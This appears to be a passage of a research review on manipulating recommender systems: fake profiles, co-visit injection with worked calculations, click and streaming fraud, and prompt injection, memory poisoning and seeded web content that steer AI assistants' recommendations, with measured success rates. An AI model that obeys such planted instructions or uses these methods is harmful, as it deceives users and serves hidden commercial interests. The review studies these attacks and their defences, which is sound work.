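Much of this success comes from the small size of the dataset, which has 1,429 users, 900 products and 10,261 reviews. The average product has about 11 reviews, and a 3% budget adds around 43 fake users, who all give the target top marks. On a real shop's bestseller, 43 extra ratings would be barely noticeable. The fake reviews' contribution is also hard to isolate, because the recommenders in these comparisons used only ratings. The text could affect them only by helping RAGAN choose better ratings.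 Recommenders that also use review text are a fairer test. Against DeepCoNN, one such recommender, RAGAN reached 33.2% with a budget of 0.5%, or about seven fake users, while an older attack with cruder generated reviews reached 12.2%.

RAGAN prepares all its profiles before the attack. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) instead uses language-model agents to adapt the attack as it runs. A coordinating agent assigns each fake account a role in each of up to 18 rounds. Some accounts rate popular items to test whether the platform accepts their ratings, others act as camouflage, and those with the cleanest histories promote the target. The rest do nothing. The coordinator slows the campaign down if the platform seems to be ignoring ratings, and it can replace accounts that start to look suspicious. For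 graph-based recommenders, the agents look for items that connect the target to receptive users, much like the trigger in IndirectAD.

On a small MovieLens dataset, this attack raised the share of users who saw an unpopular target in their top 10 from 0.18% to 4.0%, compared with 1.36% for the best earlier attack. On Amazon reviews, the share rose from 0.04% to 1.61%. The attack became more effective as Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of fake users from 0.5% to 3% of the population. Its hit rate was 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model and still 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B, which can run on a laptop.

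All of these experiments were run offline on public datasets, and the agent attack used a simulated platform. Its agents learned how the target was doing from the recommendations their own accounts received, which a real attacker could also do. But a real attacker would have to wait between rounds for the company to update its model, and Nguyen and colleagues' figure of about 24 minutes for a campaign excludes that delay. Mao and colleagues add that a real attacker would face registration costs, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity.

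### Detecting fake profiles

Detectors flag accounts whose ratings differ from those of real users. Typical signs are a large share of extreme ratings and unusual agreement with other accounts. Some detectors score each profile separately, and others identify groups of accounts that rate the same items.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors. One caught 89.2% of the fake profiles from an earlier language-model attack, and 88.0% of the profiles it flagged were fake. Together with its reported accuracy of 91.8%, these figures imply that about a third of the profiles in the test were fake and that the detector wrongly flagged nearly 7% of genuine users. The 88.0% would be much lower on a site with a smaller share of fakes. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 accounts were fake, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 890 of them but also flag some 6,700 real customers. A company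 could use such a list to decide which accounts to examine further, or to give their ratings less weight, but not to ban people automatically.

The same detector caught only 34.5% of the new agent attack's fake profiles, while its other reported figures imply that it flagged more than half of the genuine ones. IndirectAD produced a similar result with a different detector. Mao and colleagues measured the chance that a random fake profile would look more suspicious than a random real one. The highest value was 0.22, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

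A detector that is wrong this consistently is still useful, because reversing its scores would turn 0.22 into 0.78. The agents' fake users probably looked more normal than real people because the attack rewards accounts for staying within one point of an item's average rating, and real people are less predictable. An operator could therefore treat excessive normality as a warning sign, at least until attackers made their fake users less predictable.

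Mao and colleagues also built a simple detector that examines which items appear together in a profile. It scored 0.72 when every fake user had interacted with both the trigger and the target. When only 30% of the fake users had done so, the score fell to 0.61, about the same as for the earlier attack, but the share of users who saw the target also fell by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

Yang and colleagues used the language model GPT-Neo to measure the perplexity of reviews, which is high when the model predicts the words poorly. RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than those of the older review-writing attack, and Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that they would attract less suspicion. Low perplexity is weak evidence that a review would escape notice. The measure does detect clumsy text, but text written by a language model tends to be predictable to other language models, and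 some detectors of machine-written text flag it for that reason. Yang and colleagues did not test RAGAN against existing detectors of fake profiles because, they argued, those detectors examine only ratings.

### Fake ratings outside the laboratory

People do post false ratings on real services, though seldom with this much planning. In July 2017, CNN reported that it had identified the Reddit user behind a video, shared by President Trump, that showed him wrestling a man with the CNN logo for a head. Critics accused the network of threatening to expose a private citizen and urged one another to give its phone app one star, and many one-star ratings followed.

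This was a coordinated attempt to lower an item's rating, but it was not shilling in the strict sense, because many of the participants seem to have been real people using their own accounts. It also required no knowledge of collaborative filtering, because an app's displayed score is roughly an average. If 1,000 ratings average 4.5 stars and 500 people each add a one-star rating, the score falls to about 3.3. The campaign is good evidence that outsiders can corrupt the data a store collects, but it does not show whether the stores' recommendation algorithms then promoted the app less.

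Sellers have a more lasting motive to fake ratings. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the seller of a weight-loss supplement of paying a website to post fake reviews on Amazon. According to the complaint, the seller had told the site's operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. The fake reviews were meant to raise the rating shoppers saw, rather than to get the product into anyone's personal recommendations.

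Amazon has said that it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. That figure indicates the scale of the attempts, or at least of what the company's filters treated as attempts, but not how many fake reviews got through. It also doesn't separate reviews meant to persuade shoppers from those meant to influence an algorithm, a distinction that even the people who write them may not make, since a single fake review can do both. Such totals also leave open how much shilling harms a recommender's performance in a real-life setting and which kinds of users it affects most. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018) studied both questions in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*

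### The claim about Amazon, Sony and eBay

Research papers often justify studying shilling by stating that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported suffering such attacks. Yang and colleagues repeat this statement, citing two earlier papers, including one by Lin and colleagues. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* also repeats it, citing Lam and Riedl. Lam and Riedl's first page does mention all three companies, citing news stories, but it describes three different kinds of deception.

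In the Sony case, the company deceived people who read film advertisements, and no recommender was involved. ABC News' *Movie Notes* (2001) reported that Sony had admitted inventing a film critic, David Manning of *The Ridgefield Press*, and printing his praise in its advertisements. The Connecticut newspaper was real but had no film critic and did not know that Sony was using its name. The state's attorney general began investigating possible deceptive advertising. Lam and Riedl put the word "recommendations" in quotation marks when they described the case, but later papers dropped this qualification as they shortened the story.

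Lam and Riedl wrote that Amazon had found its recommenders open to some abuse on at least two occasions. But the best-known incident of that period, in 2002, involved product-page visits that influenced an "also shopped for" list, not fake ratings.

eBay members bought good feedback from one another to improve their reputations. This was real rating fraud for gain, and it resembles the fake reviews that the Federal Trade Commission pursued years later. However, buyers used eBay's feedback score to decide whether to trust a seller. Everyone saw the same score, and it did not predict what a particular buyer would like. None of the three examples includes a company's report that fake user profiles had manipulated its collaborative filtering.

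## Fake visits, clicks and plays on live platforms

Recommenders can learn from page visits as well as ratings. Shops and video sites log which pages each visitor opens, and many use these logs to build lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". The logs are easier to corrupt than ratings, because a script that opens two pages in a row leaves much the same record as a person interested in both. An attacker does not have to write reviews and, on some sites, does not even need an account.

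### Counting what people view together

A co-visit happens when one user views two items, for example by watching one video after another in the same browser session. A co-visitation recommender keeps a graph that records the total visits to each item and the number of co-visits for each pair of items that someone has viewed together. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) was the first systematic study of how to attack such a graph.

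An earlier attack secretly added visits to one victim's browsing history, which changed only that person's recommendations. Fake co-visits go into counts that the site uses for everybody, so *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) classifies them, like fake ratings, as poisoning.

A site cannot simply rank items by co-visits, because people view very popular items together with almost everything. It divides by the items' own visits to correct for this. Yang, Gong and Cai give the following formula, which they take from a paper published by Amazon:

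similarity of A and B = co-visits / √(visits to A × visits to B)

The page for item A then lists the few items with the highest similarity to A.

Suppose A has 10,000 visits, and the last item on its list has 3,000 visits and 120 co-visits with A. That item's similarity is 120 / √(10,000 × 3,000), or about 0.0219. A little-known item has 200 visits and 2 co-visits with A, for a similarity of only 0.0014. Each fake co-visit opens both pages, so it adds one co-visit, one visit to A and one visit to the little-known item. After 32 of them, the similarities are:

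little-known item: 34 / √(10,032 × 232) ≈ 0.0223

last item on the list: 120 / √(10,032 × 3,000) ≈ 0.0219

The little-known item takes the last place on A's list. After 31 fake co-visits it would still have been just short.

Obscure items take the fewest fake co-visits to promote because their few visits keep the divisor small. If the promoted item had 20,000 visits instead of 200, and still only 2 co-visits with A, the attacker would need 311 fake co-visits. The number of visits to A makes no difference, since it appears in both similarities and cancels out. Popular pages still take more fake co-visits to attack, because the items already on their lists tend to have more co-visits.

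YouTube's published formula had no square root, which made the advantage much larger. Under that formula, the item with 200 visits would need 7 fake co-visits and the item with 20,000 would need 832. YouTube also kept videos below a minimum number of views off its lists. If the minimum were 500, the little-known item would need 300 more views before it could appear on them, but a script can supply those too.

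### Choosing which pages to attack

An attacker can create only so many fake co-visits before the site notices, so the next problem is where to spend them. For each page *j*, the attacker works out the cost *c*ⱼ, the number of fake co-visits that would put the target on that page's list, and estimates the page's share of the site's future visits, *p*ⱼ, from its past visits. With a total budget of *m*, the attacker's problem is:

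maximise Σ *a*ⱼ*p*ⱼ, subject to Σ *a*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ≤ *m*

where *a*ⱼ is 1 if the attacker chooses page *j* and 0 if not. This is the same problem as packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable things. For example, 400 fake co-visits might buy a place on one page with 50,000 visits, or on twelve pages like A, which have 120,000 visits between them.

Demoting an item is harder because an outsider cannot delete real co-visits. The attacker has to promote enough lower-ranked items to push the target off the list. If the target is third on a list of five, the attacker has to raise the fourth, fifth and sixth items above it.

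How well an attacker can calculate these costs depends on what the site makes public. Yang, Gong and Cai define three levels of knowledge:

- With high knowledge, the attacker has the whole graph and the minimum number of visits, perhaps from an insider.
- With medium knowledge, the attacker can see every item's recommendation list and visit count, as on YouTube.
- With low knowledge, the attacker can see only the lists, as on eBay and Amazon.

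The medium-knowledge attacker makes cautious estimates of the missing values. The least popular item on any list is used to estimate the minimum, and the visit counts limit how many co-visits a listed item can have. These estimates are usually too high, so the attacker adds fake co-visits gradually and stops as soon as the target appears. The low-knowledge attacker must also guess the visit counts from public details such as the number of reviews. This attacker halves the weights used for guessing if the target appears on a list sooner than expected, and doubles them if it doesn't appear.

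In simulations with 100,000 items and 5,000 fake co-visits, the low-knowledge attack still had nearly a third of the effect of the high-knowledge one. The optimised attack did better than two simpler attacks, one that started with the most popular pages and one that chose pages at random.

### The live test on five sites

Yang, Gong and Cai then attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn from a single server. They disguised its address by sending the visits through a commercial service that had more than 100 servers around the world and cost about $10 a month. Their script waited for random intervals between visits and paired only items that had similar keywords or were in the same category. On each site they chose 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating the hidden numbers and three weeks on the attack.

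The clearest result was on YouTube. The script made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over the three weeks, and played each video for about three minutes so that the view would count. By the end, the average promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos, which had a combined total of more than 600,000 views. More than half of the attempts on individual videos succeeded.

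The 600,000 figure counts past views of the other videos, an average of about 3,000 each. The researchers did not measure how many people later saw the promoted videos or clicked on them. They avoided very popular videos because they lacked the computing power to attack them.

The other four sites hid their visit counts, and the attack was less effective there:

- eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers registered ten fake accounts by hand. They attacked fewer pages than on YouTube, and a smaller share of the attempts succeeded.
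- Amazon showed lists based on views only for products with fewer than about five purchases in a certain period. Better-selling products had lists based on purchases, which the researchers considered too expensive to fake.
- On Yelp, the average promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others. Some listed restaurants could not be displaced, perhaps because they had paid for their places.
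- On LinkedIn, where the "items" are people's profiles, the average promoted person appeared on about 15 more lists. The researchers used five real accounts because the site asks for detailed personal information.

The evidence for promotion is strong, particularly on YouTube, because a randomly chosen video is unlikely to appear on 200 new lists by chance. The evidence for demotion is weaker, because items also drop off lists for ordinary reasons and the researchers do not compare the demoted items with similar ones they left alone. The results also describe the sites as they were about ten years ago. Google had already published a more complex deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang, Gong and Cai did not know whether their attack would work against it.

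### The ethics of the test and the proposed defences

Yang, Gong and Cai wrote that they knew of no way to get these results without affecting the real sites. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that their university's rules on research with human subjects did not require a full review. In a further test, on YouTube's personalized recommendations, they attacked only 25 accounts they had created themselves.

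The researchers' discussion of risk covers the companies and the users who received altered recommendations. It leaves out the real eBay sellers, Yelp restaurants and LinkedIn users whose listings or profiles were demoted. The harm to them was probably slight, but none of them had agreed to it.

The simplest proposed defence is to hide or round visit counts. When the simulated site showed visit counts only in ranges of 2,000, the medium-knowledge attack was about 40% less effective. This defence would not have helped the four sites that already hid their counts.

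Another defence is to show a puzzle that only humans can solve to visitors who open pages unusually quickly. None of the five sites did this at the time. An attacker can pay people to solve the puzzles, but that makes each fake visit slower and more expensive.

A site could also give more weight to registered users and limit how many co-visits each of them can add to a pair of items. eBay already gave registered users more weight, and ten accounts were enough to get around it. The limit looks more promising, because if each account could add only one co-visit per pair, the attacker in the earlier example would need 32 accounts instead of one script. A site could also look for obscure items that suddenly gain many co-visits, but the researchers could not test this because only the companies have the necessary records.

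### A sex manual on a televangelist's page

Someone may have manipulated Amazon's co-visit lists as early as December 2002. On the page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a book by the Christian televangelist Pat Robertson, the list "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items" included a guide to anal sex for men. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, relaying a CNET story, reported that Amazon removed the link after being alerted to it. An Amazon spokeswoman said an investigation had found that the link did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items while shopping.

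That statement suggests that a small number of people created the link, presumably as a joke at Robertson's expense. But Amazon did not say who they were, how many visits they made or whether they used a script. Some of the traffic may have come from people who had heard about the list. One commenter in *Amazon doctors recommendations* (2002), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, had received the page's address from a friend. Anyone who opened the page and clicked on the sex manual out of curiosity would have strengthened the link unintentionally. The case is therefore weak evidence of a planned attack, though it is good evidence that unusual traffic could change a prominent list.

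### Click fraud on Taobao

Sellers of poor products on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, have a commercial reason to fake clicks. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which groups of paid workers click on several popular products and on the poor one. The recommender then treats the products as related and shows the poor one to people looking at the popular ones.

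Choosing popular products gives the workers a large audience but is probably inefficient. In Yang, Gong and Cai's simulations, starting with the most popular pages worked less well than weighing each page's audience against the number of fake visits it needed. The fraudsters may not know how many visits each page needs, or their clicks may be so cheap that efficiency hardly matters.

In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (2023), Yu, Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Alibaba, tested ways to detect these clicks. Their Taobao dataset had about 3.1 million links between 996,000 customers and 382,000 products, where each link means a customer clicked on a product. Experts had labeled 0.62% of the links fraudulent and 3.53% legitimate, and the rest had no label. A second dataset, from a public competition, had 1.05 million links, of which 2.86% were labeled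 fraudulent.

An earlier detector, RICD, looks for groups of accounts that have nearly all clicked on the same products. The new detector, GFDN, combines these click patterns with details about the customers and products, and learns from the experts' labels.

| Detector | Dataset | Fraudulent clicks it found | Flagged clicks that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | Taobao | 100% | 48.3% |
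| RICD | Competition | 61.7% | 39.1% |
| GFDN | Taobao | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| GFDN | Competition | 87.5% | 61.5% |

Yu and colleagues attribute RICD's poor results to an overly strict definition of a group, which makes it miss fraudulent clicks on unpopular products. That explanation fits the competition data but not the Taobao data, where RICD missed nothing and its problem was false alarms. It may have missed nothing there partly because one of the experts' methods was to search for dense groups of clicks, as RICD does.

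As with the detectors of fake profiles, a larger share of GFDN's alarms would probably be false on the whole site than in the test, where about 15% of the labelled Taobao links were fraudulent. If only 1% of all clicks were fraudulent, about 42% of the clicks it flagged would be fraudulent at the same error rates, compared with 92.5% in the test.

*Online E-Commerce Fraud* describes a fraud detector that its developers deployed on Taobao, and reports an accuracy of 98.16% there. That figure means little if fraud is rare, because a detector that never flagged anything could score just as high.

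These papers are good evidence that the attack happens on Taobao often enough for Alibaba to spend money stopping it. But they measure how well detectors find fake clicks, not how many shoppers saw or bought the promoted products.

### Michael Smith's automated listeners

The best-documented case of fake activity on live platforms is that of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician whom the US prosecuted for using automated accounts to play songs he owned. He wanted royalties and did not need a recommender to show the songs to anybody. The only models he had to fool were the streaming services' fraud detectors.

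The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) explains that a streaming service pays a share of its revenue into a pool, which is divided in proportion to plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and real listeners play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. Somebody who adds 10 million fake plays collects about $47,600, and the value of every real play falls by nearly 5%. The calculation is simple division and involves no learned model, and fake plays corrupt the result just as false ratings corrupt an average.

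Smith began in 2017. That October, according to the indictment, Smith calculated that 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, could play 661,440 songs a day and earn about $1.2 million a year at half a cent per play. Each fake listener would have to play 636 songs a day, or one about every two and a quarter minutes around the clock. Smith later had as many as 10,000 streaming accounts. Paid helpers registered them under invented names, often on family plans because those cost less per user, and Smith paid for them with debit cards issued to fictitious employees.

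Smith's main difficulty was that the services watched for sudden jumps in a song's plays. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to an accomplice in 2019. Smith avoided this by owning far more songs. A total of 661,440 daily plays averages about 66,000 per song across ten songs, but fewer than seven across 100,000. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied thousands of computer-generated songs a week. Smith gave them random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to invented artists, such as "Calm Baseball".

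This was an evasion attack on the services' fraud detectors. Smith made a large total change out of many small ones, like an attacker who slightly changes every pixel of an image. But Smith didn't need a gradient, because Smith could tell from the services' removals which songs had received too many plays.

Smith spread the plays across many songs, which hid the individual songs better than it hid their common owner. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026) quotes a statement from prosecutors that the fake accounts used family plans on YouTube Music to play his songs 80.9 million times in April 2023. Family-plan listeners there played Taylor Swift's songs a combined 9.3 million times that month. A check on total plays per rights holder should have caught this easily, though invented artist names and several distributors may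 have made the total harder to see.

Some companies noticed. The US Department of Justice lists warnings from a distributor in 2018 and a streaming service in 2019, and Smith denied any fraud both times. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit organisation that distributes some of these royalties, stopped paying Smith, whose representatives told it that a human had written all the music. Smith was therefore trying to deceive the people who review suspicious cases as well as evade the software.

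The services' defences seem to have differed widely. According to *Musician accused of $10m AI streaming fraud scam pleads not guilty (report)*, Spotify told Music Business Worldwide that only about $60,000 of the $10 million named in the indictment came from its service, although it typically accounts for around half of all streaming. The figure is Spotify's own, and it does not show that Spotify's detection would have stopped the whole scheme, because Smith could have moved accounts to other services once Spotify became difficult to exploit.

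Smith first pleaded not guilty, but in March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud under a deal with prosecutors. On October 6, 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). Smith must also give up almost $8.1 million and spend two years under supervision after leaving prison. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Man makes $8m using bots to stream his AI-generated music*. Smith had asked for probation, arguing that the losses were spread so widely that no single artist had suffered much.

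## Companies that planted recommendations in AI assistants

Many people now ask an AI assistant what to buy instead of browsing a shop's list. The assistant's answer can depend on the user's question, web pages it looks up, and notes it has saved about the user. Outsiders can influence all three, and companies have started to do so.

### The "Summarize with AI" button

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to plant recommendations in AI assistants. The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and the link's address contains a prompt, which the assistant runs as though the user had typed it. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company, for example as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". If the assistant complies,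 it saves this as one of the user's preferences. When the user asks about cryptocurrency weeks later, the assistant may favour the company because of the saved note.

This is a form of prompt injection, the planting of text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Links work well for this because the planted text reaches the assistant as the user's own message, which the assistant is supposed to follow even if it ignores instructions in web pages.

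Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports over 50 companies, apparently confusing companies with prompts. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory.

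The companies needed little technical skill, because a free software package, CiteMET, and some website plugins supply ready-made code for the buttons. The makers market these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft's report is strong evidence that companies tried this, but it does not measure whether they succeeded. It gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how much the recommendations changed. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The researchers found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count of 31 companies is probably too low, because the researchers only saw links sent by email.

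### A false note in one user's memory

*Memory* here means a store of short notes that the assistant keeps between conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe how it works in two steps. In the first conversation, the assistant reads the input *U* and may add notes to the store *M*:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

where *W* is whatever decides what to save. In a later conversation with input *U*′, the assistant retrieves the notes that seem relevant and writes its answer:

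answer = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

Here *R* is the retrieval step and *G* is the language model. The attacker changes only *M*. The model's weights stay the same, and other users get the same answers as before.

This attack poisons stored data. Each false note affects only one user, so the attacker needs a click from every victim, and the victim can delete the note. False training data can affect everyone who uses the model, and the owner may have to retrain the model to remove its influence. But a false note may have nothing to outweigh it. Fake ratings are mixed with thousands of genuine ones, while the assistant's memory for a user may contain only one entry about where to read about cryptocurrency.

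The attack works only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it later and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately. They hid instructions in documents instead of links, and used language models to search for wording that would work across many documents and many false memories. When the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of 500 tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. The wording made a big difference, since a simpler attack that put the false memory in an invented user review succeeded in 4.2% of tests on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude.

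The note then mattered almost only when the user raised a related subject. Across six models, the retrieval step found it in 90 to 95% of conversations on related topics and 3 to 8% of the others. GPT-5.5 acted on a retrieved note in 54% of related conversations. Multiplying its three rates gives a rough estimate for the whole attack:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Pulipaka and colleagues report success rates for the whole attack of 41% to 73.9% across models on related topics, and 0 to 1% on unrelated ones. This restriction matters little to a company selling accounting software, which only needs the note to work when somebody asks about such software. Commercial goals were also among the easiest to plant.

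These percentages do not show how well the buttons work. The prompts Microsoft found should be weaker because they were plain requests that nobody seems to have optimised in this way, but stronger because they arrived as the user's own message. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the results show that planting is possible on live services but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

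How often an assistant retrieves planted entries also depends on the design of its memory store. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of five memory systems, two systems retrieved planted entries in over 80% of later tasks, while another, Graphiti, did so in 33%. Some assistants don't use retrieval. Hermes, an agent described in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), loads its saved memory at the start of every session, so a false entry is always in the model's context.

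### Articles written for AI search

An attacker can also change what the assistant finds on the web, without altering the user's memory. An assistant with web search retrieves pages and passes their text to the language model, which writes one answer from them. Marketers call getting a product into that answer generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Some of it is ordinary advertising, such as writing clearer product pages, and some is fraud.

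In March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed that fake reviews could get AI chatbots to recommend a product that did not exist. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that an industry insider, working at CCTV's request, invented a wristband named Apollo-9 with "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider used generative engine optimization (GEO) software bought on a shopping site to publish reviews by made-up customers and experts. A popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several were three days later. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), one chatbot recommended it to people who asked about smart wristbands in general.

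CCTV's demonstration, in effect a live test by journalists, proves that the method can work. But CCTV chose what to broadcast, and the reports do not include the number of questions it asked or the number of failed attempts. The sellers' claims are weaker evidence. One seller told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, investigated a real GEO operation. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts posted them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, increasingly as "top ten" lists. On the video platform Bilibili, the median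 account had nine followers. Hardly anyone read these articles, so the network presumably depended on search engines and assistants to find them.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine Chinese and American assistants shopping questions. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that mentions a client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Answers to a second set of questions mentioned the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the same category 68% of the time.

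Tang and colleagues compared the lesser-known client brands only with market leaders, not with similar brands that had bought no articles, so the 52% does not show how much the articles helped. They also found no relationship between how many articles promoted a client and how often assistants named it. The articles may still matter, perhaps because a few well-placed ones account for the whole effect. In an earlier set of answers, assistants named the client 59% of the time when at least one page they cited mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. A brand's real popularity could explain part of that correlation.

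The influence is clearer in individual answers. The network had published 1,185 articles about a bicycle brand, many of them ranking it as the "king" above four "queens". Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated this invented hierarchy in two of three runs, but Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When Tang and colleagues asked about a stock-advice company that the network had defended, 19 of 25 answers still mentioned that a regulator had penalised it.

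### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

A company can plant recommendations without thousands of accounts if assistants keep reading the same few pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this possibility in deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. 404 Media covered the Cornell research in June 2026 in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, and noted that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors were already seeing large amounts of promotional text.

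The Cornell researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel an internet contract, through three open-source agents. For each agent and topic, they found the page of user-written content that came up most often. They then reran the questions and intercepted the search results, so they changed nothing on the live web. Whenever that page appeared, they added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to its snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a link. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin.

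| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Share of those runs whose report named the invention | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline range of 38 to 51% comes from the middle column, which counts only runs where the agent found the altered page. Across all runs, including those where the agent did not find the page, the range was 22 to 37%. Results also varied by subject. When an agent found the altered page, it named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30%.

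After an early draft became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said they were facing such attacks and changed how they moderated. The researchers then tested one agent on 460 questions about supplements. It retrieved the altered text in 21.5% of runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%.

A real attacker would find this harder in some ways. The researchers put their words straight into the snippet, whereas someone commenting on Reddit cannot choose which sentence a search engine will extract. To partly address this, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic, and the agents then named the invention in 18 to 31% of all runs. But the experiment did not include moderators, who might delete the comment before any agent read it. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind current ones.

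The evidence on commercial agents is more limited. Zhang and colleagues could not intercept the agents' searches, so they only counted citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that the same Reddit comment would have a much better chance of reaching Google's agent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, lists earlier tests on commercial services. In one, researchers used pages they controlled to change what Bing and Perplexity favored. Another gave Perplexity the addresses of the altered pages, so it did not test whether Perplexity would find them on its own.

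Automatic detection did not work well. Filters that look for clumsy text would have removed the wrong comments, because the planted sentences were more fluent than real Reddit comments. Blocking all user-written pages stopped the attack and lowered one agent's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt, however, that the score measures what readers lose without first-hand advice.

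### Instructions that backfire

The Apollo-9 reviews and the Reddit comments contained false claims but no instructions to the model. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, compared the two approaches in an offline experiment. Models read 40 documents about wireless earbuds and ranked the products. Four documents covered the target brand, Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them.

In Paeng's tests, a hidden instruction to recommend the brand raised its share of top-two places from 17% to 40% with GPT-4o-mini. The same instruction cut the share from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Paeng replaced the instruction with ordinary persuasion, such as an emotional story and a false claim to be number one, the share with Sonnet rose to 70%. A company may therefore hurt its own product by using hidden commands but do very well by lying in its marketing.

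A version of the document that combined the instruction with persuasion and extra length was worse for the brand than having no document. With the altered document, Opus never ranked the earbuds in the top two in 50 trials. When Paeng removed that document and kept the other three, Opus ranked them in the top two 28% of the time. A dishonest competitor could exploit this by planting a clumsy instruction in a page about a rival's product. Paeng attributes the difference between the two model families to safety training, but the experiment does not isolate that cause, since the GPT models also had safety training.

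### What Microsoft, Google and Chinese regulators have done

Microsoft says it defends its own assistants by filtering known injection patterns out of prompts, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users see and delete saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, saved memories are listed under the personalisation settings. Deleting one is easy, but a user first has to suspect that it is there, and a note that calls a website a trusted source looks much like a preference the user might have expressed.

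Other developers could add warnings to the assistant's standing instructions, but Pulipaka and colleagues found these unreliable. An optimised set of warnings cut Kimi K2.6's rate of saving false memories to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attackers adapted their wording to the warnings. The same warnings kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under both the original and adapted attacks.

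Google's spam policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and says it extended existing rules and added no new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* also calls it a clarification.

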